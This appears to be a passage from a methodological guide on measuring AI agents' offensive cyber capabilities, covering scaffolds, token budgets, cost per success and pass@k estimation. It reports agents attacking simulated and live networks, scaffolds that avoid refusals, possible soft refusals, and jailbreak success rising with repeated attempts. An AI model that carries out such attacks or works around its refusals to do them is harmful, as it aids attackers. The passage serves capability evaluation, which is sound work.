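Most testers will improve an ordinary agent rather than build something like Incalmo. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated experiments with a leading model's scaffold. The institute improved the command-line tool, rewrote the system prompt to include descriptions of common attack patterns, and changed the agent's structure so it could handle longer tasks. The model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

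To estimate pass@1, the team made 15 attempts per task with the new scaffold and 10 with the old one, each with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the old one needed. At that success rate, an attacker with a fixed token supply could make nearly eight attempts with the new scaffold for every one with the old. A larger token budget can also raise scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two cyber ranges rises with the logarithm of the computation spent on each run.

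The trends report contradicts itself about how the institute measured the 10-point gain. The main text reports the gain on the development set, in which case some of it may come from fitting the scaffold to those particular tasks. The caption under the graph refers to the institute's cyber task set and says that the tuning used a separate development set. The text also calls the old scaffold "non-optimised", while the caption calls it the institute's previous best. A gain of nearly 10 points over a previous best would be more impressive, because earlier work would already have found the easy improvements.

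Either way, the baseline was already a working agent with tools, so the figure measures the gains an experienced team had missed until it spent two more weeks looking, not the full benefit of a scaffold over bare prompting. The experiment covered one model and did not test how much another two weeks would have added.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Tools have an advantage on simulated networks that they were designed for. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead ran penetration tests, which are authorised searches for weaknesses that an attacker could use, on a large research university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each did up to ten hours of active work, and several agents received the same type of machine and the same target as the professionals.

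The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its supervisor divides the work among helper agents, and another part of the scaffold writes the helpers' instructions for each job. A separate checker tries to reproduce findings before ARTEMIS submits them. Notes, a task list and context compaction let ARTEMIS run for 16 hours, but the team counted only the first ten.

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty, with a deduction if the participant had confirmed a weakness but not exploited it. ARTEMIS with a mixture of models scored 95.2 and came second overall, behind a professional on 111.4. The version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten professionals. The researchers also ran GPT-5 in other scaffolds, which allows a comparison with the model held constant:

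| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | 0 | 0 | no findings |

CyAgent, a single-agent scaffold from the Cybench set of capture-the-flag tasks, scored about a third as much as ARTEMIS with the same model. Incalmo had succeeded on the simulated networks but stalled during early exploration in this comparison. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task structure. A toolkit that greatly raises a model's score on networks that suit it can prevent the same model from achieving anything on others.

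Some of ARTEMIS's advantage may come from the extra work it did, not just the design of its loop. It used the full ten hours, while Codex finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. The ability to keep going is part of what a scaffold contributes, but to find out how much the helpers and the supervisor added, a tester would need to restart the simpler agents until they had used the same time or tokens. The study also has only one run of each set-up, its samples were too small for reliable statistical tests, and the team that designed ARTEMIS also designed the scoring.

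ARTEMIS, the more elaborate scaffold, made almost no difference on short exercises. With GPT-5, it solved 18 of 37 Cybench tasks (48.6%) and CyAgent solved 17 (45.9%), a gap the researchers attribute to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and organise a long investigation but adds no security knowledge. Changing the model had a much larger effect on the same benchmark. CyAgent's published score was 35% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are from 2025, and newer models may respond differently to both scaffolds.

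Refusals also depended on the scaffold. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 refused the university task, as did MAPTA, another security agent, with GPT-5. ARTEMIS used the same models, and they did not refuse. A score of zero for Claude Code would therefore be what METR calls a spurious failure.

Tools can change which weaknesses an agent finds as well as how many. The agent ARTEMIS worked through a command line and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found through a web page. But it found a weakness on an older server that the professionals could not examine because modern browsers would not load the page. An agent with both a command line and a working browser might have found both.

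The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. The hints ranged from detailed guidance to just the machine's name, and ARTEMIS had up to two hours at each level. It found each of the four with at least one level of hint. It seems the agent could often exploit a weakness once it knew what to look for, and its main difficulty was noticing the right clue. Testers can use the same method to learn whether a failure comes from poor search or a lack of technical skill. They should report the score with hints separately, because it represents an attacker helped by a human expert.

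Even this live network lacked normal defences, because the university's technical staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would otherwise have blocked. The scores therefore don't measure the ability to avoid detection.

### One agent or several

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, tested complex agent designs under tighter control, keeping the prompts, tools and maximum budget the same. They built 20 small programs, each with one deliberate vulnerability. Ten were web services and ten were programs compiled to machine code. The agents sometimes received the source code and sometimes had access only to the running program. David and Gervais ran each of five agent designs with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, for 600 runs in total.

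A run counted as a success only if a separate program confirmed that the agent had found the right vulnerability and demonstrated its effect. The cost per run below is the cost per confirmed finding multiplied by the success rate:

| Design | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.03 | $0.058 |
| Three independent copies, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.09 | $0.143 |
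| Three copies that vote | 45.8% | $0.10 | $0.212 |
| Central planner with specialists | 36.7% | $0.04 | $0.115 |
| Two-branch hybrid | 51.7% | $0.08 | $0.155 |

The three independent copies did best. They worked separately and the scaffold kept the strongest result, so each run in effect gave one agent three attempts, at about three times the cost. The advantage came from repetition, and a tester could get something similar by running the single agent three times. It was largest when the agents had no source code, where the success rate rose from 33.3% to 53.3% (95% interval for the difference, 8 to 33 points). With source code, the gain was only 6.7 points, and the interval extends down to zero.

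Voting cost slightly more than independent work and scored lower than a single agent. Each copy voted only for its leading suspicion, and the scaffold tested at most two suspicions. With the central planner, the scaffold tested only the planner's first choice. The single agent worked through its list of suspicions until it confirmed one. The complex designs therefore discarded correct ideas that the single agent would have reached.

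That weakness is specific to these designs, and a supervisor can be useful elsewhere. ARTEMIS also has one, but it can keep starting new helpers for hours as new clues appear. The targets were also very different. The programs David and Gervais wrote have 15 to 44 lines of code, so an agent has little to remember and few places to search. The university network had thousands of machines. A complex scaffold is more likely to be worth using when the target is too large for one context or one line of investigation.

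For small exercises, a single agent with a command line is the sensible starting point. A supervisor or a voting scheme is worth adding only if it scores higher than repeated attempts by that agent at the same cost.

Providing source code affected the results more than the choice of design did. Across all five designs, success was 67.0% with the code and 32.7% without it. The three models differed by only 4.5 points. Providing source code is realistic when the test represents an attack on open-source software or an attacker who has stolen a company's code. Providing it would overstate the abilities of an outsider who can see only the running service.

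The type of target mattered most. Agents succeeded in 74.3% of runs on web services and 25.3% on compiled programs. Part of that gap comes from four compiled programs on which no run succeeded. In 49 of the 60 runs where the agent had the source code for one of these four, it named the right kind of vulnerability but did not confirm it. The exploits may have been too difficult, but when every model in every design fails at the same point, a tester should first have a person solve the task to make sure the checking program can register a success.

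## How long to let each attempt run

An agent can also fail a task because the tester stopped it. Testers cap the tokens, turns, hours or money an agent may use, because a stuck agent would otherwise go on spending money indefinitely. An agent that reaches the cap one command short of the flag scores zero, the same as an agent that never understood the task. Changing the cap can therefore change the score as much as changing the scaffold does.

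Limits set in turns, hours and tokens are hard to compare. The scaffold sends the whole context back to the model at every turn, so rereading takes up most of the token budget in a long attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts the usual limits on two programming benchmarks into tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a turn. On TerminalBench, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens. These rates would differ for other models and scaffolds, and a time limit also penalises a model running on a busy server.

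A larger token budget doesn't help if the context fills up first. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to a context that holds 200,000, the context is full after 100 turns. By then the agent has processed about 10 million tokens, because it rereads the whole context every turn, and raising the budget to 50 million would make no difference. Context compaction removes this obstacle by freeing most of the context. In the scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used, compaction starts once the context passes 130,000 tokens.

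### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

Low limits on the length of an attempt used to have little effect on scores. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that many older models soon lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake, so a longer attempt mostly cost more. To find out whether this was still true, AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold used compaction, and Irregular's used a similar method.

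Both groups of models did better with larger token budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks, which is about six tasks if AISI used the same 71 that McFadyen and colleagues describe. AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber testers typically allow.

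On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That budget increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern held that far, the model would need around 650 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%.

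Single attempts were cheap. At AISI's limit, they cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Most of the expense comes from running many attempts. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI acknowledges that it tested only cyber tasks, and that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to give precise success rates at any given budget. It also could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. It compared models in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the newer models themselves are better at using a long attempt. But they may just write better summaries when the scaffold compacts their context. A tester would have to run the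 older and newer models with and without compaction to find out.

### A network attack with up to 100 million tokens

Budgets matter even more on a cyber range, where an agent must complete most of the steps before it can attempt the last one. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to resemble a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

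The first model to do so was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, later finished in one of ten attempts with the same token limit, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights, so people who run their own copy can set the token limit as high as they can afford.

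AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have seen partial progress but no complete attack.

A small budget can also hide differences between models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, another model with public weights, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so the two would have looked equally capable if the budget had ended around that step. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a similar split in AISI's chart of steps against tokens, where the lines for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early and those for the newest climb steeply after 1 million tokens.

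Several lines in AISI's April chart are based on 10 or 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. Part of any change in slope at that point may therefore come from the change in sample.

It is also unclear how much more the best models would achieve beyond 100 million tokens. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the cap and expected it to get further with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who used data from the newer version, found that its average progress levelled off before the cap, at a high level but short of completion. The two findings are compatible. An attempt that has completed all 32 steps cannot progress further, so the average flattens as more attempts finish, and the remaining attempts may have been stuck on something that more tokens would not solve.

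AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and AISI notes that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. An agent can therefore use tens of millions of tokens on noisy trial and error. On a defended network, someone might notice and shut it out long before it reached the token cap, so these results are better evidence of what large token budgets achieve against weakly protected targets than against well-defended ones.

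### Where more tokens added little

METR's result on software tasks was quite different. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary time horizon. A researcher comparing scaffolds had worried that the model had too few tokens, because its score had not clearly levelled off at 8 million. METR had also said in 2025 that it set its token limits high enough for success rates to plateau.

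The kind of task seems more likely than the age of the model to explain the difference, although the scaffolds differed too. McFadyen and colleagues found that Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, was still improving at 50 million tokens on capture-the-flag tasks, as were the other nine models they examined.

Other software results are mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on average across six models. On TerminalBench, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues describe both benchmarks as having little headroom, but the TerminalBench increase was less than half a doubling. Per doubling, TerminalBench gained about 2.8 points and SWE-Bench Pro about 0.3, so only SWE-Bench Pro was nearly flat. Longer software projects may also need far more tokens. AISI cites a result from Epoch AI's MirrorCode,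 a test in which the model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

Outside software, the gains were just as uneven. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the team used only twelve of them. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. That fits most of these results, but not those on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can also run code.

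### Drawing the curve and finding a plateau

A tester does not need a separate set of attempts for every budget. Attempts made at one high cap can supply the whole curve:

1. Run each attempt up to the largest budget the project can afford, and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded.
2. For any smaller budget, count an attempt as a success if the agent had succeeded by then and as a failure if it had not.
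3. Plot the share of successes against tokens, with a logarithmic scale for the tokens so that every doubling takes up the same width.

On a plot of success rate against the logarithm of the budget, a straight line means that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the success rate. A line that flattens as the budget grows suggests a plateau.

METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, warns that such a curve may differ from one made with separately capped attempts. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may explore widely at first, while one that knows it has 5 million may go straight for the most likely answer. The curve could then understate what the agent would achieve under a small cap. METR says the size of this effect is unclear. Evaluators could check for it by running a few attempts at a small cap and telling the agent its budget.

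The curve can also overstate an agent's performance when no program confirms its answer. It counts a task as solved from the first correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues withheld feedback and scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This problem doesn't arise in capture-the-flag tasks, because the agent can stop as soon as the scaffold accepts the flag.

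To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as weak growth. For example, a model that scores 58% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million has a slope of 6.6 and is clearly still improving. On a small test, very few late successes can push the slope above 1. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the token budget are enough. Testers should therefore report the slope and the number of late successes, because "still rising" could describe either a few late successes or a steady climb.

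How failed attempts end can also indicate whether more tokens would help. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models received feedback, about 99% of failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, so more tokens would probably have changed little. On TerminalBench, 39% of failed attempts ran out of tokens. If many failed attempts reach the token limit, the tester should raise it before drawing conclusions about the model.

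Some curves are still rising at the largest budget the tester can afford, so the highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The tester can still publish the curve and choose the point that matches the attacker in question, since a criminal with a few hundred dollars will stop at a lower budget than a state agency. A cap that was high enough for last year's models may be too low now. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Berkeley research institute MIRI, describes the largest useful budget as growing over time.

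### Cost per success

Letting each attempt run longer can make success cheaper. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If an agent retries one task and the attempts are independent, this is the average amount an attacker would spend to succeed once.

The first two rows below show how a budget can cost five times as much per attempt but less per success. The figures are invented.

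| Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | $40 | |
| $10 | 30% | $33 | $32 |
| $20 | 40% | $50 | $100 |

The last column compares each budget with the one in the row above. Over a hundred attempts, raising the budget from $10 to $20 per attempt costs an extra $1,000 and yields ten more successes, which is $100 per additional success.

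AISI and Irregular expected cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget grows, and on their difficult tasks it did. A very small budget produces almost no successes, while a very large one mostly prolongs attempts in which the agent has already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point to measure capability without overspending. That point shows how cheaply an attacker could succeed, but the model's success rate there may be well below its maximum. In the table, a tester who settled on $10 attempts would record 30% for a model that can reach 40%. The success rate at the plateau is a better guide to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and cost per success helps to show who could afford the attack.

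The calculation should use the actual average length of the attempts, which is shorter than the cap because an agent that succeeds early stops early. It is also best to calculate the figure separately for each task. If a model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the others, an average across all of them wrongly implies that repeated attempts would eventually solve any task.

Small samples make the cost per success very uncertain. If the 5% in the first row came from one success in 20 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%. The cost per success could be anywhere from about $8 to well over $1,000, and the difference between $40 and $33 could easily be due to chance.

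Testers can free up resources for longer attempts by running fewer repeats on tasks where the result is soon clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method, reports that on a typical test of 200 questions with ten repeats each, the program removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions.

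### How a tight cap shortens a time horizon

Longer tasks take agents more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly. AISI also gives a rough guide of millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week. This guide is loose at best, because a working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour, and the fitted relationship would predict a smaller increase.

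The invented results below show what this does to a time horizon at 80% reliability:

| Time a skilled human needs | Success with 50 million tokens | Success with 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 5% |

With the larger budget, the model's horizon is 8 hours. With the smaller one, it is a little over an hour, because the agent runs out of tokens on most of the longer tasks. In practice, testers estimate the horizon by fitting a smooth curve to the results on all tasks, but failures caused by the token cap lower that estimate too.

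AISI found gaps of about this size. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is doubtful, because AISI said in May that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours long and that, without the smaller cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate comes from extending the fitted curve past the data.

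The cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from a large budget. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time nearly 40% shorter.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for tracking trends. Using the same cap makes results comparable from year to year, and even the strongest models still fail some tasks under it. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time.

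## How many attempts to count

Even with a generous budget, an attempt can fail through bad luck, so testers usually run each task several times. They then have to turn those runs into a score. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack, for example, support very different figures:

| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that one attempt succeeds | 30% |
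| pass@3 | The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds | 71% |
| Success on all three | The chance that three attempts in a row succeed | 0.8% |
| Best of ten | The highest score among the ten attempts | 32 of 32 steps |

Best-of-k suits tasks with a graded score, such as the number of steps completed. On a pass-or-fail task it is the same as pass@k, if someone can tell which attempt was best. Pass^k measures success on all k attempts. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

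### What counts as one attempt

All of these measures assume that the attempts are independent. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, applies this strictly. Every attempt starts with a fresh environment and an empty history, and the agent receives no feedback from earlier attempts. The researchers repeat an attempt only if an infrastructure fault spoiled it, and they keep the spoiled attempt on record. If a task stays unavailable, they treat the whole evaluation as incomplete instead of dropping the task. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. A dangerous-capability test should handle refusals differently, because METR's reasons for treating them as spurious failures apply to every attempt.

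Attempts are also easy to confuse with guesses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on 39 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and allowed up to three flag submissions per run. It ran every task three times and averaged the results. The score is therefore pass@1 with up to three guesses per run, though it could be mistaken for pass@3.

### Estimating pass@k

Making only five attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded gives a very noisy measure of pass@5, because each task yields a single yes or no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a better method to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. For pass@k, they made more than k attempts at each task and calculated the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contained a success.

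Suppose c of n attempts at a task succeeded. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

1. There are C(n,k) groups of k attempts.
2. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n−c,k) of those groups contain only failures.
3. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

The tester calculates this for each task and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, which means it would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times. If p is the true chance that one attempt succeeds, the attempts in any group of k, picked without looking at the results, all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The ratio in the formula is the share of such groups in which every attempt fails, so its expected value is also (1−p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by adding up the estimate over every possible number of successes.

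If a task has one success in ten attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 0.50, because 126 of the 252 possible groups of five leave out the successful attempt. A simpler method puts the observed 10% success rate into 1 − (1−p)^5, which gives 0.41. This is equivalent to drawing five results from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can turn up several times, whereas the unbiased method draws five different attempts.

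This example alone doesn't show which figure is better. If the true success rate is exactly 10%, the true pass@5 is 0.41, and the simpler method happened to be right. But a model with that success rate will often have no successes in ten attempts, or two or three. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the simpler method gives 0.35 and the unbiased one gives 0.41. The simpler method's average is low because one success too few lowers its estimate more than one too many raises it. Its estimate is 0 for no successes, 0.41 for one and 0.67 for two.

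The unbiased formula needs at least k attempts, and its estimates are still noisy if the number of attempts, n, is only slightly larger than k. A single success gives an estimate of k ÷ n. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI calculated pass@12 from 16 attempts in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. One lucky success in 16 would then give an estimate of 0.75, and a second would raise it to 0.95. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts and reported k only up to 100. Keeping k to half of n or less is a sensible rule.

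Tuning a model for pass@1 may lower its pass@k. Repeated attempts help most when they differ, and a higher temperature setting makes a model's output more random. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Wei and colleagues finetuned a model on its own successful attempts at cyber tasks. After ten rounds, the model solved more of the development tasks at the first attempt but did worse when it had many attempts, because its solutions had become less varied.

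### The same average with different tasks behind it

Two models with the same average pass@1 on a benchmark can have different average pass@k. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of two tasks has an average pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65, on each task. Another model that never solves the first task and has a 20% chance on the second also has an average pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@10 is zero on the first task and 0.89 on the second, which averages to 0.45.

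Real benchmarks show much larger differences. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. An attempt succeeded if its entry would have won a medal. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions at pass@1 and 34.1% at pass@8. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, eight attempts would have raised the score to 77%. Instead, the model tended to win medals in the same competitions each time, and extra attempts helped little with the rest.

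Putting a benchmark's average into 1 − (1−p)^k therefore overstates pass@k, often by a lot. To calculate it correctly, readers need the number of successes and attempts for each task, which a report can give in one extra table.

### What ten failures leave open

If all ten attempts at a task fail, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to ten. The true success rate may still be well above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, a tester can look for the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

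(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

It takes about 300 failures to lower this bound to 1%. Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. That would cost about $580,000 for one task, at the average of around $10 that AISI paid for a long cyber attempt.

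### Hundreds and thousands of attempts

Researchers can make that many attempts on short programming and mathematics problems because each attempt takes little compute. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, they made only 250 because each attempt was a full agent run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

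Repeating a cheap model could also cost less than running a better one once. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt with GPT-4o in the same scaffold solved 24% for $39.

The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a model rarely shows, but only if the model already has some of that ability.

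Brown and colleagues found that success often kept rising steadily over several tenfold increases in attempts. This is odd because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks very fast as attempts increase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the steady rise to how difficulty varies across tasks. The four invented tasks below illustrate this.

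| Attempts | Task at 10% | Task at 1% | Task at 0.1% | Task at 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |

The chance of solving a given task rises from near zero to near certainty over about two tenfold increases in the number of attempts. As the chance for one task levels off, the chance for the next starts to rise, so the average keeps rising at about the same pace.

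Schaeffer and colleagues make this precise. For one task, −log(pass@k) is approximately (1−p)^k once k is large, so every extra attempt shrinks it by the same factor. The average over tasks can instead follow a power law:

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here the quantity shrinks much more slowly, by the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, this happens only if the benchmark has enough tasks with success rates close to zero. Specifically, the density of tasks with success rate p must be proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0.

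The researchers tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, success meant jailbreaking the model, or getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse. The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every request eventually succeeded against this model, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

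When a dangerous-capability test allows many attempts per task (a large k), the results depend mostly on the tasks where a test with few attempts records only failures.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Several methods try to estimate, from a much smaller number of attempts, how a model would do with thousands. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), using data with 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. They hid most of the attempts, made a prediction from the rest and compared it with the full record.

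The most common method fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and extends it. It predicted poorly, sometimes giving success rates above 100%. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the pattern at small k may differ from the one at large k. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the new study, consistently underestimated success at large k.

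The new method has two parts. It fits a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the spread of success rates across tasks, using the counts of successes and attempts directly. It also decides where to spend the remaining attempts:

1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among these, pick the one with the fewest attempts.
3. Make another attempt at it, update the counts and repeat.

Most attempts then go to hard tasks, which matter most at large k. The predictions were the closest to the true values across the models and datasets studied. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell from the real data how much the choice of tasks contributed. In simulations, it helped most when a benchmark had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones.

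The method can't distinguish an impossible task from one the model very rarely solves. A beta distribution assumes that every task has some chance of success, so the predicted score approaches 100% as k grows. If a model lacks the necessary knowledge, that prediction is too high, which is the safer error. The researchers could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Their data cover programming, mathematics and jailbreaks, where an attempt is short. Ten attempts on a cyber range provide very little data for any such method, so a prediction from them should have a wide interval.

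### Attempts in published tests

Developers and institutes have counted very different numbers of attempts per task. Wei and colleagues list 3 in the Cybench paper, 5 for NYU CTF (another set of cyber tasks) and 10 in the joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI counted 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic counted 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts would have a 14% chance of solving it at least once in 3 attempts (pass@3), a 40% chance in 10 and a 79% chance in 30. Readers can compare scores from two of these reports only if they can recalculate them for the same number of attempts.

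Comparisons within one report are safer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives pass@10 on the 40 Cybench tasks for a new model, CWM, and three others. CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 25%, Llama 4 Maverick 17.5% and gpt-oss-120b 27.5%. The evaluators noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general strategies without carrying them out, which they considered a possible soft refusal. Ten attempts may not correct for this, because a model that tends to hold back on a certain task may do so every time.

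OpenAI's MLE-bench reports its attempts more clearly than most tests of autonomy. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times per competition, and plotted pass@k only up to half the number of runs. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one, so a tester who compared only those two scores would conclude that the models were equally good. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours per attempt instead of 24 raised its pass@1 from 8.7% to 11.8%, a considerably smaller gain than it got from six separate attempts totalling up to 144 hours.

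However, the agents in MLE-bench could check whether an entry was valid but did not see its score. Someone with eight entries from o1-preview would have to work out which one deserved a medal, and would reach 34.1% only by choosing correctly every time.

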